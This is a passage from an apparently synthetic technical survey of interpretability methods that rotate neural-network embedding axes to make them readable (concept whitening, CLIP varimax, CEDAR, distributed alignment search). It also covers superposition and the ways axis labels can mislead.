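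Bau and colleagues then multiplied the 256 units of this layer by a random orthogonal matrix. The number of detected concepts fell by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. Random directions are therefore much less readable than the network's own units. This would hold even if the measure, which considers only the highest values on each axis, also counted concepts at the lowest values. Flipping all the signs of a random rotation gives another rotation that is just as likely, so counting both ends would at most double the expected number of concepts, leaving it below half the original number.

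The rotation need not reduce accuracy, because the next layer can undo it. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also tested whether a network can learn from rotated vectors. They took an AlexNet that recognised 365 kinds of scene with 50.3% accuracy, froze its lower layers and trained new upper layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with one. The similar results fit the earlier argument that plain gradient descent does equally well on rotated data, apart from random variation.

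Bau and colleagues compared the units only with random axes. They did not try a rotation chosen by quartimax or ICA, which might produce more readable axes than the units.

### Why units can have meaning when word vectors' columns do not

Skip-gram's objective contains only dot products, so training does not favor any particular set of axes. But in an image classifier, a function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately. Godfrey and colleagues showed that later layers cannot undo a general rotation applied just before a ReLU, so the choice of axes affects what the network computes.

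This may cause units to line up with concepts. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a unit that points towards dogs can respond to dogs and output zero for most other things. A unit that points halfway between dogs and lamps responds to both, and later layers need other units to separate them. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and fixed axes can still be unreadable. The training task also matters. When Zhou and colleagues examined versions of AlexNet that had learned from tasks without human labels, such as solving puzzles made from pictures, they found many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The version that had learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors.

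The vectors passed between a transformer's blocks can be rotated about as freely as word embeddings, and Ashkboos and colleagues' method does this without changing the model's output. Inside each block, however, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating the axes there would generally change the output.

### Building concepts into an image classifier

Researchers can also retrain a network so that its axes match chosen concepts. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) did this by replacing a batch normalisation layer, which gives each unit a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a module that fully whitens the data by also removing the correlations between units. The module then rotates the result so that its axes line up with the concepts.

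The user supplies example images for each concept. Let mⱼ be the average whitened vector of the images for concept j, and let qⱼ be the axis reserved for it. The module looks for axes of length 1, at right angles to one another, that maximize

q₁·m₁ + q₂·m₂ + … + qₖ·mₖ.

Each axis thus moves towards its concept's average, but the axes must stay perpendicular, so they can't line up exactly with the averages of related concepts. For example, if the averages of two concepts are (2, 1) and (1, 2), they are only 37 degrees apart. The best pair of axes is (1, 0) and (0, 1), which leaves each axis 27 degrees from its concept's average.

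The formula above has a fast exact solution. Densifier's repair step, applied to a matrix whose columns are the averages, turns them into the nearest set of axes at right angles. Chen and colleagues, however, called this problem generally NP-hard, meaning that no fast exact method is known, and approached a solution in small steps. They still needed these steps in practice, because a convolutional layer has a value for every position in the image. They combined these values by taking the largest in each small patch and averaging the results, which the exact solution does not cover.

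The network trains on its main task for 20 batches of images with the rotation fixed. The program then updates the rotation using the concept images and repeats the cycle. Retraining is necessary because batch normalisation usually comes just before a ReLU, so later layers cannot simply undo the change.

Chen and colleagues took four trained networks that recognise 365 kinds of scene, replaced one layer in each and trained them for one more pass through the data. They took their concepts from a collection with 80 kinds of labelled object, such as "person" and "airplane". The figures are averages over different positions of the new layer and over five runs, each with three randomly chosen concepts. "Top five" counts an answer as correct if the right scene is among the network's five best guesses.

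| Network | Original accuracy | Change with concept whitening, in points | Original accuracy, top five | Change with concept whitening, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | −0.3 | 84.2% | −0.4 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | −0.6 | 84.6% | −0.4 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | +0.2 | 85.1% | +0.1 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | +0.2 | 85.2% | +0.4 |

No score fell by more than 0.6 points, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the module "does not hurt performance". But the modified networks were trained for an extra pass through the data, which can raise accuracy by itself. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, new upper layers raised AlexNet's accuracy by 1.6 points without rotation. A fairer comparison would give the original networks the same extra training.

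An axis can also represent something simpler than the concept it is named after. With the module in the sixteenth layer of ResNet18, the ten images with the highest values on the "airplane" axis all showed airplanes. With the module in the second layer, they mostly showed something white or grey on a blue background, and a photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on the "airplane" axis than on the "bed" axis. Early layers cannot detect airplanes, so the rotation aligns the axis with the closest feature they can detect.

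Chen and colleagues also report that concepts became easier to separate. The average cosine between images of two different concepts was about 0.74 in a standard ResNet18 and 0.05 in one with concept whitening. Rotation does not change cosines, so most of this improvement must come from the whitening and the retraining, and it is not evidence that the axes match the concepts they are named after.

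Batch normalisation seems to make individual units harder to interpret. When Zhou and colleagues added it to AlexNet, they found clearly fewer concept detectors, although accuracy rose slightly, from about 50.0% to 50.5%. They suspect that batch normalisation "whitens" each layer, which lets the network rotate its axes easily during training. This explanation is doubtful because batch normalisation scales each unit separately and leaves the correlations between units in place, so its result still depends on the choice of axes.

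### Testing CLIP for preferred directions

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, turns images and texts into vectors in a shared space and places an image close to texts that describe it. It can classify photographs without further training. To tell landbirds from waterbirds, it compares a photograph's vector with the vectors of the texts "a landbird" and "a waterbird" and picks the closer one. Because this comparison uses only cosines, rotating the finished vectors does not change the classification as long as images and texts get the same rotation. Word embeddings can likewise be rotated without changing their cosines.

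Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, first asked whether these vectors have preferred directions that a rotation could find. Their test has four steps:

1. Stack the image vectors as rows of a table, take its singular value decomposition, and keep the columns of U, except the first, which mostly reflects the average image. All columns of U have length 1, so unequal variances cannot pass for structure.
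2. Compute how far the columns are from a normal distribution, using either their average excess kurtosis or the highest varimax score that any rotation can reach.
3. Give every row its own random rotation and compute the score again. Repeat this many times.
4. Compare the real score with the scores of the rotated copies.

Rotating the whole table with a single matrix would preserve any pattern in the vectors and change only its orientation. Rotating each vector separately keeps its length but spreads the directions evenly, so the scores of the rotated copies serve as a baseline for vectors with no special direction.

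For photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, both scores were far outside the range of the copies. For images of pure noise, the p-values were 0.62 with kurtosis and 0.81 with varimax, so the scores were typical of vectors without preferred directions. Random vectors not produced by CLIP had p-values of 0.55 and 0.60. The test therefore does not seem to find structure in noise. A positive result means only that some directions differ from others, and people might still not recognise what those directions represent.

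To find the axes, Zhao and colleagues keep the k strongest singular vectors and apply varimax. With D as the diagonal matrix of singular values and R as the rotation, each image gets a row of UDR and each concept a column of VR. Multiplying the two tables back together gives

(UDR)(VR)ᵀ = UDRRᵀVᵀ = UDVᵀ,

the same approximation as without varimax. Any loss of accuracy therefore comes from discarding dimensions, not from rotating those that remain.

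Zhao and colleagues describe each axis by the images and texts with the highest values on it. For one rotated axis, which they picked by hand, the top images were photographs of butterflies feeding on flowers, while those for its unrotated counterpart were a mix of furniture and animals. For a second axis, chosen at random, the top texts mentioned drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a screwdriver set. These things have a shape in common, but the texts for the unrotated axis also started with drumsticks, followed by a bayonet lug, popsicles and bristles, so the improvement is less obvious. They did not ask other people to judge the axes.

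They measured accuracy on three image datasets in which an irrelevant feature can mislead a classifier: the background behind a bird (Waterbirds), the location of a wildlife camera (iWildCam) and glasses when the task is to classify hair colour (CelebA). They reduced CLIP's 512 dimensions to 50 rotated axes, then removed the axes that appeared to encode the misleading feature. "Worst group" is the accuracy on the hardest combination, such as waterbirds photographed against land.

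| Vectors | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | iWildCam | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 84.8% | 38.1% | 6.2% | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| 50 axes | 85.5% | 39.0% | 3.8% | 78.1% | 74.9% |
| 50 axes without misleading ones | 89.6% | 60.7% | 18.8% | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The reduction to 50 axes lowered average accuracy on two of the three collections, by 2.4 points on iWildCam and 3.1 on CelebA. Removing the misleading axes more than made up for this. The 22.6-point gain for the worst group in Waterbirds shows a practical use for axes that people can identify and delete. But people have to know in advance what is misleading. Zhao and colleagues used texts describing the backgrounds, locations or glasses to find the axes to delete. They did not try removing unrotated axes in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from varimax.

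### CEDAR: a rotation trained for short explanations

Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, train a rotation so that a few coordinates describe each image. Their method, CEDAR, works on vectors already produced by CLIP and similar models. Yamagiwa and colleagues had measured what remains of a word vector when only its largest components are kept. CEDAR chooses its axes based on how much of a vector is lost when the smaller components are dropped.

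For each image vector z, the program does the following:

1. Subtract the average vector b and multiply by the rotation matrix U.
2. Keep the k coordinates with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
3. Rotate back and add b.
4. Compare the result with z by adding up the absolute differences of all coordinates.

Training adjusts U to minimize the total difference. It starts by keeping all coordinates, which produces no error, and gradually lowers k to 10. It then draws k at random from 1 to 19 so that the axes do not depend on one value of k.

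The matrix has to stay orthogonal throughout. Densifier and gradient projection repair it after each step, but CEDAR writes it in a form that cannot be anything else:

U = exp(A − Aᵀ)

Here A can be any square matrix. Let B = A − Aᵀ, so that U = exp(B), where exp is the matrix exponential, I + B + B²/2 + B³/6 + …. Transposing B flips its sign, so Uᵀ = exp(Bᵀ) = exp(−B), which is the inverse of exp(B). Hence UᵀU = I for any A, and ordinary gradient descent can adjust the entries of A freely. In two dimensions, B = [0, −θ; θ, 0] gives a rotation by the angle θ. This form excludes reflections, but this does not matter here because flipping the sign of an axis does not affect which coordinates are largest.

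The four invented words from the first section illustrate the objective, if we keep one coordinate per word and skip the subtraction of the average. On the old axes, the errors for italy, china, minister and chairman are 3, 2, 3 and 2, a total of 10. On the "country" and "office" axes, they are 0, 2, 0 and 2, a total of 4. The better axes still lose information. After rotating back, china has the same vector as italy, (3, 3), and chairman has the same vector as minister.

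The errors are sums of absolute values in the original coordinates. A rotation can change such sums, so rotating the CLIP vectors before training could lead CEDAR to different axes. Quartimax and ICA do not have this problem, as long as the program finds the best solution.

#### Naming the axes

Because CLIP puts texts in the same space as images, CEDAR can name its axes automatically. It compares each axis's direction with the text vectors of a fixed vocabulary and picks the word with the highest cosine. It named one axis "lure", and the images with the highest values on that axis show caught fish and anglers. It named others "printer", "grandfather" and "analog". Every axis gets a name, even if the best match is poor. The name also describes only the positive end of the axis, although step 2 keeps large negative values too. Park and colleagues' rotated word embeddings often had unrelated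 words at the two ends of an axis, and an image could be mislabelled if the same happens here.

For models that write captions, the program can instead pass the shortened vectors to the text generator. With ten coordinates kept, BLIP, a 2022 captioning model, described one photograph as "a dog standing on the grass".

#### What people preferred

Kubaty and colleagues ran three small user studies. Two compared CEDAR with a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder on vectors from the image-text model CoCa.

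| Participants | Images | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 8 | Choose between two lists of five concepts | Preferred CEDAR's lists overall |
| 22 | 8 | Select all fitting concepts from six, three per method | Usually selected two or three of CEDAR's, and none or one of the autoencoder's |
| 21 | 10 | Rate three captions per image on a three-point scale | Rated CEDAR's captions almost as high as those from full vectors |

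The caption study is the most informative about rotation because it compared captions from CEDAR and the full vectors with captions from vectors shortened on their original axes. People mostly gave this last group of captions the lowest rating, so CEDAR's higher ratings were due to the rotation.

The other two studies are weaker evidence. Eight images is a small sample, so the results could depend on which images were chosen, however many people judged them. Participants also rated whole explanations of images rather than whether the top images on an axis belong together, which is what an intrusion test measures. A few dozen readable axes out of 768 would be enough to explain eight photographs well.

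#### Compared with sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoders in this comparison had 6,144 latents, eight times CLIP's 768 dimensions. Kubaty and colleagues set each method to leave the same share of the variance unexplained, then counted how many coordinates or latents it used per image. They also trained a classifier on the original CLIP vectors and tested it on the shortened ones. Its cross-entropy measures error and is lower when the classifier gives more probability to the right label.

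| Method | Active, 25% unexplained | Cross-entropy | Active, 35% unexplained | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEDAR | 11.5 | 2.087 | 2.7 | 3.351 |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 4.2 | 1.946 | 1.6 | 3.327 |
| TopK autoencoder | 7.0 | 2.068 | 2.8 | 3.413 |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 8.1 | 2.062 | 3.4 | 3.491 |
| ReLU autoencoder | 27.3 | 2.456 | 6.8 | 3.978 |

At 25%, CEDAR needed nearly three times as many active features as BatchTopK, the best autoencoder, and the classifier made larger errors. The gap narrowed for shorter explanations, and at 35% CEDAR came second on both measures. But at 35% CEDAR scored 0.247 on a measure of whether images keep the same neighbours, and BatchTopK scored 0.323.

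Counting active features puts CEDAR at a disadvantage in one respect, because picking one of 6,144 latents conveys more information than picking one of 768 coordinates. Kubaty and colleagues therefore also computed the logarithm of the number of possible selections. BatchTopK still did better, with 33 against CEDAR's 57 at 25% and 13 against 16 at 35%. This measure ignores the size of each active value, which an explanation also has to state, and CEDAR has more active values.

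The training conditions, if anything, favoured CEDAR, which had trained with about 10 active coordinates, whereas BatchTopK had trained with an average of 32 active latents and was then limited to about four. The result therefore does not support the abstract's claim that a suitable change of axes eliminates the need for longer lists of features. Rotation alone makes CLIP's vectors much easier to summarise, but a longer list summarises them better. One reason could be superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

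A rotation keeps all the information in the original vector if all 768 coordinates are kept, since multiplying by Uᵀ recovers the vector exactly. An autoencoder generally recovers only an approximation. But people read only a short explanation of each image, which leaves out a quarter or more of the variance. Kubaty and colleagues did not compare CEDAR with other rotations, so it is unclear whether the trained rotation improves on varimax or ICA.

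### Rotations that isolate a variable in a language model

The methods above look for axes on which words or images have readable values. In a language model, one can also change the value on an axis and observe the output to test whether the model uses that axis. Geiger, Wu and colleagues do this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Their method, distributed alignment search, starts with a hypothesis about how a network solves a task. For example, the network might store whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural and use this to choose the verb.

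The program runs the network on two inputs, such as a sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. It rotates the internal vectors of both at a chosen layer, replaces a few coordinates of the first with those of the second, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. If those coordinates hold the variable, in this case grammatical number, the first sentence should now get a plural verb. Training adjusts the rotation so that as many swaps as possible have the predicted effect. In Geiger and colleagues' experiments, this method found variables that a search over single units had missed because the network had spread them over several units.

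As Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), a successful swap does not prove that the network normally uses the axis. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is 1 for plural sentences and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, though later layers would respond if it changed. The network passes on whether the subject is singular or plural by some other route. Swapping either coordinate alone has no effect. But giving the singular vector (−1, 0) the plural vector's position on the axis halfway between them, (1, 1)/√2, produces (0, 1). The second coordinate is now active and can change the verb, although it played no part in the network's original choice. A trained rotation can find such an axis because training rewards only the effect on the output.

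### Borrowing names from another model

Naming the axes of each new language model from scratch takes a lot of work. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Atlas-Alignment* by matching a new model to one whose features already have names. Their reference is a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 labelled latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024. They run both models on the same texts and use Procrustes, the method that Yamagiwa and colleagues used for translation, to bring the two sets of vectors as close together as possible. The two spaces have different numbers of dimensions, so the matrix that maps one to the other is not square, but it still preserves the lengths of the new model's vectors and the angles between them.

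One test on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, measured how well the mapping could find each of 454 units with reliable descriptions from texts about its concept. The score, which is 1 if the right unit always comes first, was 0.97 for Procrustes and 0.80 for the next best method. Linear regression, which can stretch the space as well as rotate it, scored 0.03.

Matching individual latents was harder. For 100 randomly chosen latents, Puri and colleagues ranked texts by the mapped direction and checked whether the texts that activate the latent came first. Average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was between 0.36 and 0.49 across the models and layers in their main comparison, against about 0.05 by chance. A mapped direction therefore captures much of a latent's meaning but often ranks unrelated texts above relevant ones, so the name it takes from that latent still needs checking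 in the new model.

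## Concepts that do not fit on one axis

Many axes remain unreadable after rotation. In Musil and Mareček's intrusion test, people found the planted word in 42% of the questions about ICA axes. If they always found it at readable ends and guessed at the others, about 280 of the 1,024 ends were readable, so at least 230 of the 512 axes had no readable end. The number of unreadable axes may be lower, because people can miss the planted word even when the rest of the list is coherent.

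Some of these axes may hold only noise, and no rotation can find preferred axes in normally distributed data. Rotation can also fail when there are more concepts than axes or when the concepts' directions are not at right angles.

### More concepts than axes

An embedding with 300 dimensions can have at most 300 axes at right angles to each other. It can represent more than 300 concepts through superposition, but then their directions cannot all be at right angles.

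For example, three concepts could lie in one plane with their directions 120 degrees apart, with ships at (1, 0), plants at (−0.5, 0.87) and meals at (−0.5, −0.87). The first axis matches ships exactly. Plants and meals lie towards opposite ends of the second axis, each 30 degrees away from it. No rotation can match more than one concept exactly, because no two of the three directions are at right angles.

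Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a program given the three directions can still identify a word's concepts. It takes the dot product of the word's vector with each direction and replaces negative results with zero. For a word that is only about ships, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the program correctly returns 1, 0 and 0. But if all three concepts apply equally to a word, its vector is (0, 0), the same as for a word with none of them. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts apply at once.

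*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can lead a network to store more concepts than it has dimensions. A small network was trained to compress five numbers, one for each concept, into two and then restore all five, with a ReLU as the last step. When the five numbers were rarely zero, the network stored the two most important concepts at right angles and dropped the others. When each number was zero 80% of the time, it stored four concepts as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more concepts than they had dimensions.

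Rotation can handle opposite pairs, because an axis can hold one concept at each end. In a larger network with 400 concepts and 30 dimensions, concepts usually formed such pairs over a wide range of settings. These pairs are probably rare in word embeddings, since Park and colleagues rarely found both ends of a rotated axis coherent. The pentagon is harder to align, because if an axis runs through one of its five concepts, the other four are 18 or 36 degrees from the nearest axis.

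A 300-dimensional embedding can hold 3,000 concepts that overlap very little, with their directions all between 84 and 96 degrees apart. No axis can then be within 42 degrees of two of them. Since there are only 300 axes, at least 2,700 of the concepts are more than 42 degrees from every axis, whatever the rotation.

PCA, factor analysis and ICA return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. Researchers who expected superposition therefore turned to overcomplete dictionaries, which contain more directions than dimensions and are usually learned with sparse autoencoders. Elhage and colleagues also considered training models without superposition, but expected them to perform much worse. Learning the directions after training doesn't change the model, but nobody knows in advance how many to look for.

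### Too many concepts or badly chosen axes

Kubaty and colleagues developed CEDAR to test whether much of the apparent mixing of concepts comes from badly chosen axes rather than a shortage of dimensions. When two concepts are at right angles but the axes don't line up with them, both coordinates respond to both concepts. Shi and colleagues do not count this as superposition, because the concepts are still at right angles. Rotation preserves angles, so it can correct badly chosen axes but cannot separate concepts that are not at right angles.

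A coordinate that responds to several unrelated things could therefore have either cause. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found neurons in the Pythia language models that responded to both a particular compound word and unrelated phrases. The sum of three neurons' activations identified one compound almost perfectly. The researchers took this as evidence of superposition, but did not try to show that the layer held more concepts than neurons. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found neurons that responded to several concepts even in networks with enough room to give every concept its own neuron, because the random starting weights can push several concepts towards the same one.

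A sparse autoencoder has many latents, but good scores do not establish that they match human concepts. Makelov and colleagues (2025) used data with only two clusters and found that a random dictionary of 1,000 directions could score better on the usual training objective than the best dictionary of two. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting positions, and these scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

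Both explanations may be partly right. CEDAR's rotation made image vectors easier to summarise, but the best sparse autoencoder did better. According to Shi and colleagues, no one has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Elhage and colleagues note that word embeddings can also hold concepts in superposition, but their experiments do not show how many concepts they hold this way.

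### Related concepts and right angles

Axes at right angles cannot always match even two concepts. Suppose the directions for law and crime are 60 degrees apart. If the first axis runs through law, the second must be at 90 degrees to it and can come no closer than 30 degrees to crime. The best compromise is to turn both axes outwards, so that each is 15 degrees from its concept. The axes cannot both be closer than that, because they would then be less than 15 + 60 + 15 = 90 degrees apart.

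With this compromise, a word that is only about law and has a vector of length 1 scores cos 15° = 0.97 on the law axis and cos 75° = 0.26 on the crime axis. A law word with a vector four times as long scores 1.04 on the crime axis, more than a word that is only about crime and has a vector of length 1. The highest-scoring words on the crime axis can therefore include words about contracts.

The distortion grows with the number of related concepts. If every pair is 60 degrees apart, the best axes are off from the concepts' directions by 19 degrees for three concepts and 29 degrees for ten, and the error approaches 45 degrees as more are added. An oblique rotation would avoid these errors, but it can change the cosines between words.

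The error can be smaller in real embeddings. In *Axis Tour*, Yamagiwa and colleagues placed related ICA axes next to each other, and these neighbors had an average cosine of 0.244, or an angle of 76 degrees. That is 14 degrees short of a right angle, so the unavoidable error for a typical pair is only about 7 degrees per axis. Clusters of several related axes, such as those for laws, courts and lawsuits, will have larger errors.

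Concepts that often occur together can still have perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues gave their networks pairs of concepts that were always present or absent together. With two pairs in two dimensions, the network put the two members of each pair at right angles. With three pairs, two dimensions were too few for this, so the network put the members of each pair side by side. When the concepts were present more often, some pairs, a and b, merged into a single direction, (a + b)/√2. The network no longer stored the difference between a and b, so neither a rotation nor a longer dictionary could have separated them.

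In another experiment, the network had to store two groups of ten concepts in ten dimensions, where concepts in the same group tended to occur together. It gave each group ten directions nearly at right angles to one another, so one could rotate the axes to match either group, but not both. By analogy, a rotation computed only from legal words might produce better legal axes than one computed from the whole vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues see this approach as a way to study narrow sets of data, but warn that it cannot explain the whole model.

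ICA has trouble with related concepts even when their directions are at right angles, because its columns must be uncorrelated. Suppose words' values for law and crime have a correlation of 0.5. Correlations behave like cosines, and 0.5 is the cosine of 60 degrees, so by the same argument about angles, two uncorrelated columns cannot both correlate above 0.97 with the values they are meant to represent. Rothe and colleagues assumed that Densifier's three properties were uncorrelated, but warn that this might not hold for other combinations, such as sentiment and the rest of a word's meaning.

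### Concepts that need several dimensions

A single axis puts words in order from low to high, which does not suit the days of the week, since Sunday comes just before Monday. A circle represents them better. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each following day is 51.4 degrees further round, the coordinates are as follows:

| Day | Axis 1 | Axis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
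| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same value on axis 1, as do Thursday and Friday. Someone who looked at each axis alone might call axis 1 "Monday" and axis 2 "middle of the week against weekend". Rotating these two axes does not help. The fourth powers of all 14 coordinates add up to 5.25 in every orientation, so every pair of axes gets the same quartimax score. A rotation can still be useful because it can collect the circle in two coordinates and leave the others free, but a person then has to read those two together.

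*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found such circles for days and months in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them for calculations with days and months, such as finding which day comes a given number of days after another. According to Shi and colleagues, changing only the part of the internal vector that lies in the plane of the circle had most of the effect of changing the whole vector in these tests. A model can have clear circles without being able to calculate with them. GPT-2's smallest version has them, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months correctly, roughly as many as by guessing.

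The circles may also consist of simpler parts. Prieto and colleagues (2026) produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated concepts, each with its own direction, into fewer dimensions. If the circle of months forms this way, January is next to February because the two occur in similar contexts, and the circle is a case of superposition.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B represents uncertainty between two days. It uses 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", covering all 21 pairs of days and five levels of confidence. If the model could store only a position on a ring of days, uncertainty between Monday and Wednesday would look the same as Tuesday. With a separate direction for each day, Monday and Wednesday can both be active at once, and their average points towards Tuesday but lies only 0.62 of the ring's radius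 from the centre.

Sparse autoencoders do not represent curves compactly either. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) tested five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders used far more latents to represent a curve than the curve has dimensions, and each latent typically responded to only one stretch of it. To represent calendar years, most of the autoencoders used some latents for decades and others for the last digit. Someone who looked at one of these latents could describe it accurately without noticing the larger pattern.

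### When the top words mislead

A coherent list of top words can be a poor guide to what an axis represents. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed people the sentences with the highest values on single coordinates of BERT's sentence vectors. People found a pattern in 80% of the lists for 25 coordinates, but also in 82% of the lists for 33 random directions, compared with 14% of the lists of randomly chosen sentences, according to Shi and colleagues. Sentences at the far end of any direction tend to lie close together, so they often have something in common. The experiment did not include rotated axes, which may well be better than random ones, but it shows that finding a theme is too easy a test of whether an axis matches a concept.

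The pattern people found in a coordinate also depended on which texts they looked at. One coordinate was given three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of sentences. Across four collections, people found an average of 2.5 different patterns per coordinate. A label based on news articles may therefore be wrong for medical texts.

#### Words further down the list

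Superposition can produce an axis whose highest-scoring words all fit one concept, while the words below them are a mix of related and unrelated ones. Suppose a 300-dimensional embedding stores its concepts in random directions of length 1, and one axis lines up exactly with the concept of ships. Two random directions typically overlap by 1/√300, or 0.058. If ten unrelated concepts apply fully to each word, they typically shift its score on the ships axis up or down by √10 × 0.058 = 0.18. Words that are fully about ships still rank at the top, with scores around 1. But a word whose weak connection to ships adds only 0.3 to its score is mixed in with many unrelated words, because about 5% of unrelated words score above 0.3 by chance. In a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 2,500 words.

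Elhage and colleagues saw a similar pattern in some neurons of their small networks, where nearly all of the strongest responses came from one concept and the weaker ones from several. The results of Paulo and Belrose's intrusion test on a language model suggest the same pattern, but little is known about how well the axes of rotated word embeddings match concepts below their highest-scoring words.

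#### Labels that are too narrow

The rotation formulas can produce misleading axes when one concept includes another. Suppose the first axis stands for countries and the second for Europe, with 45 European countries at (1, 1), 150 other countries at (1, 0) and all other words at (0, 0). These axes are easy to interpret, but each European country adds 2 to the row complexity that quartimax minimizes, for a total of 90. After a 45-degree rotation, the European countries are at (1.41, 0) and add nothing, while the other countries are at (0.71, 0.71), with a suitable choice of signs, and add 0.5 each, for a total of 75. Quartimax therefore produces the rotated axes. A person would call the first one "Europe" because its top 45 words are all European countries, even though Japan scores half as much on it as France.

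Sparse autoencoders make a related error. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues (2025) found a latent that responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", which had its own latent. They attribute this to training that rewards using few latents, so a specific latent can activate in place of a general one. The words that activate the S latent most strongly would all begin with S, so reading them would not reveal that "short" is missing.

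#### Named axes and ambiguous words

Axes learned from labelled words can capture more than the concept they are named after. The ten most positive words on the Twitter sentiment axis of Rothe and colleagues include "provide", "offers" and "foundation", and those on their news axis include "expertise", "affordable" and "flexibility". These words are typical of advertisements and press releases, which use a lot of positive language. The top ten on the axis for German web pages include the words for knowledge and skills, which are typical of job advertisements. Scores on these axes still agree well with sentiment lexicons, but a neutral sentence about a company's services could score as positive.

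Words with several meanings cause errors even on a perfect axis. Arora and colleagues (2018) proved, for a simplified model of how text arises, that an ambiguous word's vector is approximately the sum of the vectors for its senses, weighted by how often each occurs. If "bank" refers to a river in 10% of its uses, its value on a river axis is about a tenth of what it would be if it always had this meaning. A low value can therefore mean either a weak connection to rivers or a strong one that rarely applies. Arora and colleagues recovered the separate senses with sparse coding, which, like sparse autoencoders, uses more directions than the embedding has dimensions.

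#### Differences between languages and cultures

An axis could also reflect how the writers of the training text group things, which may differ from one culture to another. Yamagiwa and colleagues found matching axes in seven languages, which is evidence against a strong version of this concern. They also matched axes between fastText and BERT, including axes for first names, ships and numbers, and between word embeddings and five image models. Their reference image model was trained to match images with text, which makes its agreement with word embeddings less surprising.

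These matches are based on correlations between the values of translated words or corresponding images, so matched axes can still differ in detail. For example, English and Japanese can share an axis for meals even if different dishes have the highest values on it. A stricter comparison by Li and colleagues found few axes common to English, Japanese and Chinese. This is not clear evidence of cultural differences, because many of the other axes were unstable even within one language.
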